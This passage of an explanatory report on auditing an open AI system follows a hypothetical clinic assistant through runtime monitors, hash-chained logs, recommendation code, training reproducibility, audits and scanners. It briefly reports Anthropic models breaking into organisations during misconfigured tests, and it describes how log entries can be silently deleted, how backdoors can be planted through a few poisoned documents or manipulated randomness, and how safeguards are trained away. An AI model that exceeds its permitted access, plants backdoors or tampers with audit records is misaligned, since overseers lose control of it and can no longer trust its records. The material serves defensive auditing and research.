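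Some decisions also depend on facts that a monitor can't observe, such as what the doctor intended. *Kairos* (2026) argues that in these cases a monitor which must immediately release or refuse an action will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. It proposes holding the action until more information is available. The clinic already does this when it files each draft for a doctor's approval. But approval helps only if the doctor reads the draft carefully, and Willison warns that people asked to approve too many requests start to say yes to everything. The clinic should therefore ask doctors to judge the medical content and leave the address to the code.

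A wrong setting can also defeat the rule. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) observes that a reference monitor enforces whatever policy its operator gives it, and that it is an assumption about each installation that no other routes exist. If someone at the clinic approves a whole internet domain instead of one hospital's addresses, correct code will send records to anyone in that domain. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The clinic's reviewers therefore need the live address list and network rules as well as the source code, and someone should try to send a message to a forbidden address after every change.

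### Logs that reveal tampering

The clinic also needs a record of what the assistant did, in a form that nobody can quietly rewrite. A common method is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the one before it. The hashes here are again shortened and invented:

| Entry | Action | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read record 4471 | none | 5b1e |
| 2 | Sent letter to Dr Shah | 5b1e | c7a0 |
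| 3 | Filed draft for approval | c7a0 | 19f4 |

If someone changes "Dr Shah" to "Dr Lee", the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 42d8. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, c7a0, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will notice the change.

Suppose that the person who keeps the log deletes entry 2. They put 5b1e into the last entry as its previous hash and calculate a new hash for that entry. The log now has two entries and no visible error. The same person could hide an altered entry by recalculating all the later hashes. An outside witness can prevent this by regularly storing the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness has recorded three entries ending in 19f4, the shortened log will not match.

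Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package that keeps such a log for AI agents in about 5,300 lines of Python. Anyone can check the resulting file without the agent maker's permission. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, plans to fund it through a hosted witness service. He therefore has an interest in the argument for witnesses, but the argument is sound, because a company that acts as its own witness gives its customers no additional evidence.

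Even a witness can't reveal an action missing from the log. Halo-record runs inside the agent, and Li and colleagues list agents that write their own audit logs among the problems that operating systems have no ready solution for. The clinic's monitor is a better place for the log. If the monitor logs each action before releasing it, and no action can bypass the monitor, every message that leaves the clinic has an entry.

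### Open harnesses around closed models

All of this can work with a model whose weights are secret, since the guarantees come from the code around it. Several companies now publish that code even when the model is closed. What a reader can learn depends on which part they publish and where it runs:

| Software | What a reader can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab's AI Gateway | How GitLab passes requests to models, and how it configures its agents for tasks such as code review | The models, and whether GitLab's hosted service runs the published code |
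| Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | Which actions need approval, where the checks are, and what the program sends to the model | The models, and anything the provider adds or filters on its own servers |
| NOOA | How an agent builds the model's input, which tools it offers and what state it keeps | The model, and the isolation that each operator has to provide |

GitLab's published configurations include the workflows for writing code, reviewing security and recognising false alarms about leaked passwords. GitLab also documents the attacks it expects against its agents and the controls that apply in each environment. A customer can use this information to check whether a workflow has access to a tool it doesn't need.

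A coding agent runs on the user's own computer, so users can build it from source and know which version they have. They can also test it. Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms for which the documentation did not settle whether code enforced a limit. Their earlier analysis, based on reading, held up fairly well even in these difficult cases. The tests confirmed it for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven, and overturned it for two.

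NOOA keeps the whole harness in ordinary Python, with the prompts next to the code that uses them. According to an NVIDIA forum post, this lets developers compare versions, review changes and run tests as they would with other software. Such checks matter for more than security, because NVIDIA's *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* says that the harness alone can change a model's benchmark results by more than ten percentage points. If the clinic changes its harness, it should repeat its tests of the letters even if the model stays the same.

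## Why reading code does not reveal what a model will do

The software around the clinic's model can control where a letter goes, but the letter's content depends mostly on the weights. The clinic's fifth claim, that the model has no concealed or unacceptable behaviour, is partly about that content. A company can publish a great deal of code and still reveal little about the behaviour a model has learned.

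### X's recommendation code

Twitter, now X, published the code behind its recommendations on 31 March 2023. The system estimates how likely a user is to like, retweet or reply to each post, multiplies each probability by a fixed value, and adds the results. Posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that no major platform had published such a formula before. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75.

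Suppose one post has a 10 per cent chance of a retweet and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, and another has chances of 2 and 3 per cent. If a retweet counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 and the second 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83, so the second ranks higher. Readers of the release knew the reply weight of 27 but not the four percentages, which come from trained models. Twitter withheld those models and their training data, citing users' safety and privacy, so nobody outside the company could work out why a particular user saw a particular post.

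Even the 27 was not in the code, because Twitter adjusts these values often and stored them elsewhere, so it had to publish them separately. Readers could see in the code that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. But doubling a post's score does not double its audience, because the effect depends on the competing posts and on how users respond. Narayanan points out that only Twitter could run the experiments needed to measure this effect. The company also left out the training code for most of the models that detect rule-breaking posts, in case people used it to evade detection.

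X published a rewritten system in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes documentation saying X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model based on X's Grok now estimates relevance from what each user has liked, shared and replied to. Engadget reports that X withheld the values for different interactions "for security reasons" and gave no information about the training data.

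A later update, described in xAI's *X algorithm*, added components for placing advertisements and classifying posts. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026) says that the update included a small demonstration model but not the one X uses. That analysis relied partly on language models, so it needs some caution. A developer who writes as arasmehmet read the files and concluded that they do not show how the parts work together in the live system. X had moved more of the ranking from written rules to a trained model, so readers could learn less about the ranking from the code.

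Narayanan argues that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Anyone who wants to understand such a system therefore needs the data more than the code.

### What training code, data and weights each add

If a developer publishes its training code, outsiders can read which documents its filters remove and what kinds of answer the training rewards. They can also check how the code selects and orders the data. Zingg and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can poison a model through the order alone. All this is ordinary code, so the usual benefits of public inspection apply, but readers can't tell whether the developer ran it.

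Publishing the training data lets outsiders search it for personal information, copyrighted text and benchmark questions. The clinic would care about benchmark questions because a model trained on them may score well on a medical test without being good at medicine. However, some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and the pages can change or disappear.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can test the exact model they intend to use, examine its internal activity, and keep a copy that nobody can alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this lets many more people compare a developer's claims with how its model behaves. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so benefits from the argument. The framework acknowledges that nobody can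 reproduce a model's training from the weights alone.

Someone with the code, data and weights can also repeat part of the training and check whether the result is roughly right. Zingg and colleagues argue that even then, users still rely on the developer's honesty.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Their argument concerns the most that careful outsiders could do, rather than what they usually do. Programmers write software so that other people can read and maintain it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights. The clinic's engineer can test how the model responds to an unusual patient record, but the model will receive many others. Because the model generates new text, it may also produce something harmful even if all its training data were harmless.

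The data are readable, but the collection is far too large for anyone to read in full. *OPEN-1B* reports 332 million documents, averaging 1,356 tokens each, for a model that is small by current standards. A person reading one document every four minutes, eight hours a day, would take about 7,600 years to finish. Automated tools can search the collection quickly, but only for things that somebody knows how to describe.

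Even a careful reading of a model's training data can miss some influences on its behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues had one model with a particular preference, such as a liking for owls, generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists acquired the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model. Developers of fully transparent models often use text that other models wrote, so they may publish all their data and still not know what traits came with it.

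The other major difference is that models are harder to repair than software. A software patch often changes a few lines, and users have established ways to receive it. Developers can adjust a model's weights with a little extra training, but Zingg and colleagues report that this does not reliably remove faults and sometimes only hides them better. Retraining from scratch is more dependable but very expensive. People who search an open model for weaknesses may therefore mostly help attackers, as with software that nobody repairs.

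Attackers can also use the openness. With the weights, they can cheaply train away a model's safeguards. If they know the training data, they can see which languages have little safety training and write their requests in those. If they know the filters, they can design documents that pass them. The developer can't withdraw a version that people have downloaded, and the victims may never have used the model. On the other hand, much of what researchers know about attacks on closed models came from work on open ones.

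These problems affect the clinic less than the public. The clinic would gladly replace a faulty model, and it can filter the answers because it runs its own server. Zingg and colleagues object that nobody can force users of an open model to keep a filter, which matters when the user is the attacker. The clinic has to worry more about outsiders who download the same model and practise writing letters that mislead the model. It should also be careful about training the model further on its own letters, since Tse and colleagues note that harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken safeguards.

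The contrast with software is partly a matter of degree. Outsiders can't match most published Python packages to their source either, so most users of open-source software also trust the publisher. Zingg and colleagues accept that some trust in dependencies and build tools remains. But a software project that wants a reproducible build can usually get one with known methods, an option that developers of large models have not had.

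### Why training does not repeat exactly

Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order of an addition can therefore change its result. Take a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, each 0.4 is too small to change the 100, so rounding removes it. In the second line, the two small numbers together are large enough to change the result. Real processors keep more digits, but training involves an enormous number of additions. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. A difference in the last digit changes the weights slightly, and every later step starts from the changed weights.

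*OPEN-1B* lists several other causes. Some processors round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. Some replace extremely small numbers with zero. Two kinds of processor can draw different random numbers from the same seed, the starting value for a random sequence, and changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data. Training software often has a deterministic mode that gives the same result each time on one machine, but the result may still differ on another.

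If an outsider retrains a model and gets different weights, the mismatch does not show whether the original weights were tampered with. The same problem arises with software whose builds are not reproducible. The outsider could accept weights that are close to the original, but a backdoor may need only a small change.

### Poisoned documents and backdoors

A backdoor in a model is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The developer could put one in deliberately, but so could a stranger who posts documents on websites that developers copy for training.

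*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, measured how many such documents an attacker needs. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

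The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure. Their main experiments do not establish that 250 documents could make a model do something subtler, such as recommend a wrong dose to certain patients, or that the number stays the same for much larger models. But they show that poisoned text can be so rare that a random sample is likely to miss it. If somebody had put 250 such documents among OPEN-1B's 332 million, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing one, and would then have to recognise it. Zingg and colleagues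 add that even if an auditor finds a backdoor, it is hard to prove that the developer put it there, because it may already have been in the data the developer collected.

A mathematical result sets a limit on what better tools could achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They prove two main results:

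- **Testing by questions.** The company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester who sees only inputs and answers can find an input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, an assumption on which much of internet security also depends.
- **Full access.** For certain simple networks, a tester who has all the weights and all the training data still can't efficiently tell a clean model from one with a backdoor. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, is too hard to solve.

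In the networks used for the full-access proof, most weights stay at their random starting values and only the last part is trained. Language models are built differently, so the theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the clinic's model. But if the assumption holds, no efficient detector can work for every kind of model.

In the full-access case, the dishonest company runs the published training procedure on the published data and manipulates only the random numbers. An auditor therefore has to check the source of the random numbers as well as the code and data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a hash of its dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which documents to train on and in what order. This would give the developer less control over the result, but users would still need evidence that the developer trained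 on the chosen documents.

### Tying weights to their training

Some early attempts to produce such evidence don't work well enough. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps records of its training and a verifier repeats selected parts, but researchers have found ways to defeat it. A zero-knowledge proof could establish that a training run was correct without revealing the data, but it requires too much computation from the developer.

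Verifiable training is more direct: an auditor repeats the training and gets exactly the same weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the developer calculates with extra digits and records how it rounded borderline cases, so that an auditor with a different GPU can round them the same way. This method exactly reproduced the training of a 117-million-parameter language model. The auditor had to redo all the computation, which few outsiders could afford for a large model.

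OPEN-1B, from the company Gensyn, divides that work. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and learned from 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn wrote its own versions of the basic operations, which add numbers in a fixed order on every supported processor. It published the data, a hash for every step, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every hundredth step. An auditor checks a step like this:

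1. Load the model as it was before the step.
2. Use the published seed to reconstruct exactly the text that the cluster processed.
3. Repeat the work of all 48 GPUs, one after another, on a single machine, and add the results in the cluster's order.
4. Update the weights and compare their hash with the published one.

The run took 27.8 days on 48 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. One H100 would need about 3.7 years to repeat it, assuming it worked as efficiently as the cluster. If 810 outsiders each repeated the stretch between two checkpoints, they could cover the run with a little over a day and a half of computing each on one H100. They would have to coordinate, because 810 people choosing at random would cover only about 63 per cent of the stretches. Every stretch needs to be checked because a developer who edits the weights directly has to falsify only one step.

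The method also made training about five times slower than ordinary optimised software on the same machines. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

If every step passes, the published weights came from the published data and code. The replay would expose a developer who added a backdoor through undisclosed data or by editing the weights afterward. It would not expose poisoned documents in the public web collections that Gensyn used, because an honest replay would train on them too. The guarantee covers only the pretrained model, not any later training that turns it into an assistant. *OPEN-1B* calls the library of basic operations "proprietary". Auditors who can't read or rebuild that library would rely on Gensyn for part of the check.

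Attested training lets outsiders check how a model was trained without repeating the training. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment that attests to the training code, and the code records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. An outsider checks the attestation's signature and compares all the hashes with the published files. A full public check requires open code, data and weights, so attestation makes openness more valuable.

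| Method | Largest demonstration | How outsiders check | Whom or what they still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training (2024) | 117 million parameters | An auditor repeats the whole run | The auditor |
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion parameters | Many auditors repeat separate steps | The auditors together, and the checking software |
| Attested training | Small models, and further training of existing ones | Anyone checks a signed report | The chip maker, and protection against tampering |

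Newer GPUs with isolated environments may allow attested training of larger models. But the developer usually controls the machines and could attack them physically, so a user who distrusts the developer would want an independent party to guard the hardware.

### What open data and weights have exposed

Openness has already exposed problems. LAION-5B is a public collection of about five billion captioned images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Blankvoort (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, uses LAION-5B as an example of open data enabling oversight, because anyone could examine the data that many image models had learned from. A company's secret dataset might have contained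 the same material without any outsider being able to find out.

The abuse images that investigators found made up roughly one in five million of the dataset's images, so rarity alone does not make data impossible to inspect. Investigators could search for them because child-protection organisations keep fingerprints of known abuse images, but nobody has fingerprints of a backdoor that an attacker has just invented. Developers had also already trained models on the dataset by the time the images were found. The images could be removed from the dataset, but their influence could not simply be deleted from existing weights, and nobody could list all the models derived from the dataset.

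Open weights helped researchers examine models that predict how power stations should share the work of supplying a grid. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, described the same grid in different ways, for example by renumbering its junctions, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Researchers can find errors this way without knowing the right answer. They tried 13 kinds of change on 17 models and configurations, two of which were released, trained models, and all 17 failed at least six.

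The researchers traced the effect of renumbering through one of the released models, GridSFM-Open. They ran it on both descriptions of a grid and replaced intermediate values in one run with the matching values from the other. In one case, replacing two sets of values reduced a measure of the discrepancy from about 30.5 to 0.00005. These tests and the source code pointed to an indexing bug and three poor choices in how the program prepares its input. Other kinds of change still caused large discrepancies, and the researchers have not tested a repaired model.

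Nobody could have traced the error this way through a closed service. But the faults found were in the ordinary code that prepares the input, not in the learned weights. Both released models passed and failed the same tests with random weights as with trained ones. Testing the trained weights was still useful because it showed that training had not removed the problem and had usually made the discrepancies larger. The study is good evidence for opening a whole system, but weaker evidence that people can find faults by examining weights.

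### What backdoor detectors can establish

Other researchers do search the weights for signs of poisoning. According to Zingg and colleagues, some detectors use only a model's answers and others use its internal numbers, and both kinds have found poisoned models in tests. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to recover the trigger from an open model. Detectors often fail when the poisoning has no trigger and affects the model's behaviour more generally.

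Zingg and colleagues took these tools into account and still concluded that opening the data and weights "does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". That seems slightly too strong. If a scan recovers a trigger, anyone with the weights can confirm it by typing it in, and customers of a closed model can't run such a scan. But their conclusion largely holds, because a scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence: it covers only the kinds of backdoor that its designers anticipated. Zingg and colleagues say that a much better way to scan training data, or attested training for the largest models, would change their assessment.

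It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues proved in 2025 that, for some kinds of task, a program placed around a model can correct its answers even if nobody knows whether the model has been poisoned. This works for both open and closed models, but the result is still theoretical and does not cover tasks such as writing letters.

The clinic should split its fifth claim into one about unacceptable behaviour in ordinary use and one about concealed behaviour. It can test the first. If doctors check 3,000 varied test letters and find no serious error, the clinic can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar letters would contain one. Checking ordinary letters, however many, cannot support the claim that the model has no concealed behaviour, because the trigger may not appear in any of them. The clinic can instead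 report which scans it ran and what they covered, then plan as if a backdoor might exist by limiting what the model can do and having a doctor read every draft.

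## What an audit of an open AI stack requires

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated claims by someone other than its maker. Published source code gives an auditor much of the material, but the clinic's claims also depend on weights, prompts, settings and staff. An auditor of the whole assistant would work through nine steps:

| Step | Input | Work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
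| 1. State the claims and the attacker | What the clinic wants to rely on | Word each claim so that it could prove false, and say who might attack and with what access | Written claims and a threat model |
| 2. List the components | Live machines, lock files, container images | Record every version, including weights, prompts, filters and settings, and which versions belong together | Component list |
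| 3. Mark the code behind each claim | Claims and component list | Ask which components could make the claim false | Reading list for each claim |
| 4. Review and test that code | Source at one fixed commit | Read it, run tools on it, feed it hostile inputs | Findings, then checked repairs |
| 5. Rebuild it | The same commit and lock file | Build on a separate machine | Hashes of the expected packages |
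| 6. Compare the deployment | Those hashes, the component list, live machines | Look for anything extra, missing or different | List of differences |
| 7. Evaluate the assembled system | A copy of the live system, with invented patients | Run ordinary and hostile cases | Error rates and failures |
| 8. Record the remaining doubts | Results of the earlier steps | Say what nobody examined and what the argument assumes | A conclusion for each claim, with its limits |
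| 9. Repeat after changes | Records of updates and new settings | Work out which claims a change affects | Updated conclusions |

The order is not strict. If the comparison reveals a program missing from the list, the auditor has to go back and decide which claims depend on it.

### Claims and attackers

A claim that patient data cannot be sent to unapproved addresses must specify whose actions it covers. A stranger can send the clinic a letter containing instructions for the model, and a clinic administrator can add an address to the approved list. The monitor between the assistant and the mail server stops the stranger but not the administrator.

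The threat model also determines what the auditors read. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) describes a review of YOLOv7, open-source software for recognising objects in images. One team first worked out how someone might attack it, for example by tampering with the training data. Two other consultants then spent two engineer-weeks reviewing the components that mattered most in those attacks. They found 12 security issues, five of them high-severity. In the full report, Trail of Bits (2023) concluded that the code was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles. This conclusion depends on the use as well as the code, and someone using YOLOv7 only to sort personal photographs could reasonably disregard it.

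### Component lists and the versioning gap

The clinic's lock file covers its software packages but not the weights, the prompts or the filter rules. These are easy to add, but even a complete list of versions can describe a system that doesn't work, because it doesn't show which versions are compatible.

Cesarano and Monperrus call this problem the versioning gap. Developers declare which versions of other programs their software needs, and package managers use those declarations, but nobody declares that a prompt relies on how a particular model behaves. Suppose the clinic's prompt instructs the model to put the finished letter between two markers, and the harness files whatever is between them. If a new model leaves out the second marker, the harness files the wrong text, although neither the harness nor the prompt has changed.

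A search index can fail even more quietly. Suppose the clinic lets its assistant look up treatment guidelines. An embedding model turns each guideline into a list of numbers, and the index stores these lists. The same model then turns the assistant's question into numbers, and the index returns the guideline whose numbers are closest. Here is an invented example with only two numbers per text:

| Text | Old embedding model | New embedding model |
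|---|---|---|
| Guideline on penicillin allergy | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Guideline on hip operations | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Question about penicillin allergy | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) |

With either embedding model, the question is closest to the guideline on allergy, provided the same model built the index. But if the clinic updates the embedding model and keeps the old index, the new model encodes the question as (0.1, 0.9), which is the old index's vector for the guideline on hip operations. The search returns that guideline without an error message, and the language model writes a fluent letter based on it. If the new embedding model produced three numbers instead of two, the search would probably fail outright, which would be safer.

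Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the existing documents for AI components, including model cards and "AI bills of materials", describe each component separately and do not connect them. The clinic's list therefore needs a column for the connections. The versions and hashes here are invented:

| Component | Version or hash | Has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent harness | commit 9e27 | Prompt 14 |
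| Inference server | image 51c8 | GPU driver 31, chat template 08fe |
| Weights, including number format | d3a0 | |
| Tokenizer | 77b1 | Weights d3a0 |
| Chat template | 08fe | Weights d3a0 |
| Prompt for letters | 14 | Weights d3a0, harness 9e27 |
| Settings for choosing tokens | 5 | Weights d3a0 |
| Embedding model | b6c2 | |
| Search index of guidelines | 4f9d | Embedding model b6c2 |
| Output filter rules | 6 | Prompt 14 |
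| Monitor | commit c315 | Mail server 8.2 |
| Approved addresses | 212 | Monitor c315 |
| Network rules | 19 | Monitor c315 |
| GPU driver and firmware | 31 | Inference server 51c8 |

The lockfile and the contents of the container image would go in an appendix. A short program can read the last column whenever the assistant starts, and stop the assistant from running if the embedding model's hash is no longer b6c2. Cesarano and Monperrus propose this kind of lockfile for AI systems in general.

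With the list, the clinic can also go back to a version that worked. If it kept three versions each of the weights, prompt, embedding model, index and filter, it would have tested only a few of the 243 possible combinations. An operator who uses a closed model through a programming interface can pin only its own components, since the supplier may change the model and stop offering the old one.

### How much code to read

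The reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured contains about 392 million lines of code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 1.96 million hours, or about 1,090 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

The assumed rate allows 18 seconds for each line, including the time to work out how the line affects the rest of the program. Audit reports are little help in checking this rate because they usually give the reviewers' effort in weeks but not the number of lines they read. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, since reviewers working twice as fast would still need about 545 person-years.

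The work shrinks when the auditor reviews only the code behind one claim. For each component, the auditor asks whether a mistake in it could make the claim false. The claim about patient data needs no review of the model or the inference server, as long as the machine confines them. The line counts below are illustrative:

| Code behind the claim about patient data | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
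| Monitor | 400 | 2 |
| Program for editing the address list | 1,600 | 8 |
| Network rules and mail server settings | 1,000 | 5 |
| Mail server code that reads addresses and checks credentials | 9,000 | 45 |
| Total | 12,000 | 60 |

This is about one in every 33,000 lines of the reference stack. Two reviewers could each read all of that portion in a week and a half.

The saving requires leaving out the operating system, processor and firmware, although the claim depends on them too. If the kernel's code for network filtering and access control came to 200,000 lines, reading it would add 1,000 hours, more than half a person-year. Most auditors would have to rely on other people's evidence for that code and state this as an assumption.

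An auditor can also set the scope too narrowly. A reviewer who had included only vLLM's code would probably have missed its flaw with prompt embeddings, because the flaw also involved PyTorch.

Other claims narrow the audit much less. The claim that the software has no easily found vulnerabilities covers all the code that handles external input. If that came to three million lines, reading it would take more than eight person-years.

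### The safetensors audit

One well-documented audit concerns safetensors, the file format in which the clinic should accept its model. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* explains that Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI wanted to make it the default format for saved models and ordered an outside review first. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

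Two consultants from Trail of Bits each spent a week reviewing a single commit of the library. They asked whether an attacker could use it to run code or stop a service, whether it checked the files it read, and whether its tests included hostile files. They also asked whether the format's description was precise enough for two programs to read the same file in the same way.

The auditors read the code by hand, ran static analysis and used tools to check for vulnerable dependencies. They also wrote tests that generated random sets of tensors, saved and reloaded them, and checked that nothing had changed.

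The consultants reported ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one whose severity they could not determine. Nine concerned missing or inadequate checks on data. In the most striking one, the library did not check whether a file continued after its last tensor, so an attacker could append a second file in another format. The consultants built files that were valid both as safetensors models and in the format of Keras, another machine-learning library. If the clinic's test program and its server read such a file differently, the clinic could test a harmless model and run one with a backdoor.

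A month later, Trail of Bits checked the fixes and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end. Hugging Face had also banned tensors with no elements, but it withdrew that fix because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them.

Some "resolved" findings still posed a risk. A utility for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code from the file it was converting. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, which presumably don't protect a user who clicks through them. Two other findings were resolved by improving the documentation.

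EleutherAI's headline is also broader than the evidence. The consultants rated the arithmetic, data handling and documentation of the code they reviewed as weak, and only its memory safety and error handling as strong. They also warned against treating their findings as a complete list, because they had limited time. The audit supports only the claim that two specialists looked for a week, found no serious way to attack this version of the library, and saw most of the problems they found repaired.

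*Hugging Face Vulnerability* (The Hacker News, February 2024) reported a flaw in the online service that converts models to safetensors. Any user could ask the service to convert a public model, and an attacker could have broken into it and altered the models it converted. The audit had covered the safetensors library but not this service. A clinic that accepted only safetensors files could therefore have received a tampered model in the approved format. The clinic should also compare the file's hash with one that the model's developer published.

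### Later audits of AI software

Trail of Bits has since examined larger parts of the AI stack. Its *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (2026) covers software for running PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. Three consultants spent a total of nine engineer-weeks on the assessment. The table also includes the firm's review of Meta's Private Processing.

| Audited software | Effort in weeks | Findings | High severity |
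|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors (2023) | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| YOLOv7 (2023) | 2, after threat modelling | 12 | 5 |
| Private Processing (2025) | 12 | 28 | 8 |
| ExecuTorch (2026) | 9 | 42 | 8 |

These figures can't be used to rank the four by safety, because they also depend on the size of the code and where the auditors looked. In ExecuTorch, the auditors concentrated on model file loading, memory safety and input checks, and most of their findings were again about data validation. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranged the audit, reports that the auditors said the project would benefit from a review of all its components.

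Commissioned audits have a much better record of repair than the mass searches of 2026. OSTIF (2026) counts 231 findings in the 24 audits it published in 2025. Maintainers fixed all 50 findings of medium or higher severity and 80 per cent of the others, or about 84 per cent overall, compared with 12 per cent for Anthropic's reports as of November 2026. OSTIF is describing its own work, and most of its findings were minor, but the difference is still large. One likely reason is that maintainers who take part in an audit expect the findings and have set aside time for them.

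Reading code is only part of an audit. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on Google's Private AI Compute, of which 64 went to detailed review of selected components, 15 to writing and reviewing the public report, and the remaining 21 to studying the architecture.

### What automated aids measure

Automated tools can cover the millions of lines of code that nobody will read, but each measures something different. OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives a project up to ten points for each of several development practices, such as reviewing changes, running static analysis and pinning dependencies. The scores are useful for choosing between two libraries, but Scorecard does not look for flaws in a project's own logic.

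In late 2024 and early 2025, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security company Ada Logics, examined similar practices in 25 popular open-source AI projects, including safetensors, LangChain and llama.cpp.

| What they found | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| No security static analysis | 19 |
| No published security policy | 16 |
| No automatic updates of dependencies | 14 |
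| Consistent review of all proposed changes | 0 |
| Checks on signatures or hashes of outside data | 0 |

Some of these projects may have improved since, but the clinic should not assume that popular AI software has had basic care.

The first row is the kind of result that a vulnerability scanner produces by comparing the names and versions of installed packages with a database of known flaws. A scanner can flag code that the program never runs. In a few of the 25 projects, most of the vulnerable packages belonged only to example code. A scanner can also miss a library copied into another program under a different name, and it can't report undiscovered flaws.

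A clean scan is weak evidence that an obscure package is secure. Of the 25 projects, 13 had published vulnerabilities in the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski looked for signs of earlier security work in the other 12 and found none.

AI reviewers can find new flaws and work quickly. Trail of Bits reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign for the compression library zlib in one day, a job that once took skilled researchers weeks.

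Their error rates are harder to establish, and a published false-positive rate means little without a definition of a false positive. Of the 45 AI findings that curl's maintainers assessed, 9 per cent were false alarms if any real bug counts as a success, and 89 per cent were if only vulnerabilities count.

Other published figures are not error rates. AISLE, which sells an AI reviewer, says its system found 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities disclosed in the open-source agent OpenClaw. That count leaves out the system's false alarms and the flaws that nobody found. OpenClaw reports that its team closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month on ClawHub, its marketplace for add-ons. About 460 were appeals from authors whose work an automated scanner had wrongly flagged as suspicious. Nobody can turn that into a rate without the number of add-ons scanned. Scanners of this kind also miss real attacks.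 Trail of Bits got malicious add-ons past ClawHub's detector and four others.

For assurance, the flaws that a tool misses matter more than its false alarms. Suppose that 30 per cent of packages contain an easily found flaw, and that a tool finds a share *d* of these flaws and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound packages. If the tool reports nothing, the probability that the package still has a flaw is:

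0.30 × (1 − *d*) / [0.30 × (1 − *d*) + 0.70 × 0.95]

A tool that finds 80 per cent of the flaws reduces the probability from 30 to 8 per cent, while one that finds 30 per cent reduces it only to 24 per cent. An auditor can estimate this share, *d*, by putting flaws into a copy of the code and counting how many the tool finds. Flaws from public advisories are convenient, but the auditor should also invent some, because an AI reviewer may have learned about the published ones in training.

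### Testing the assembled system

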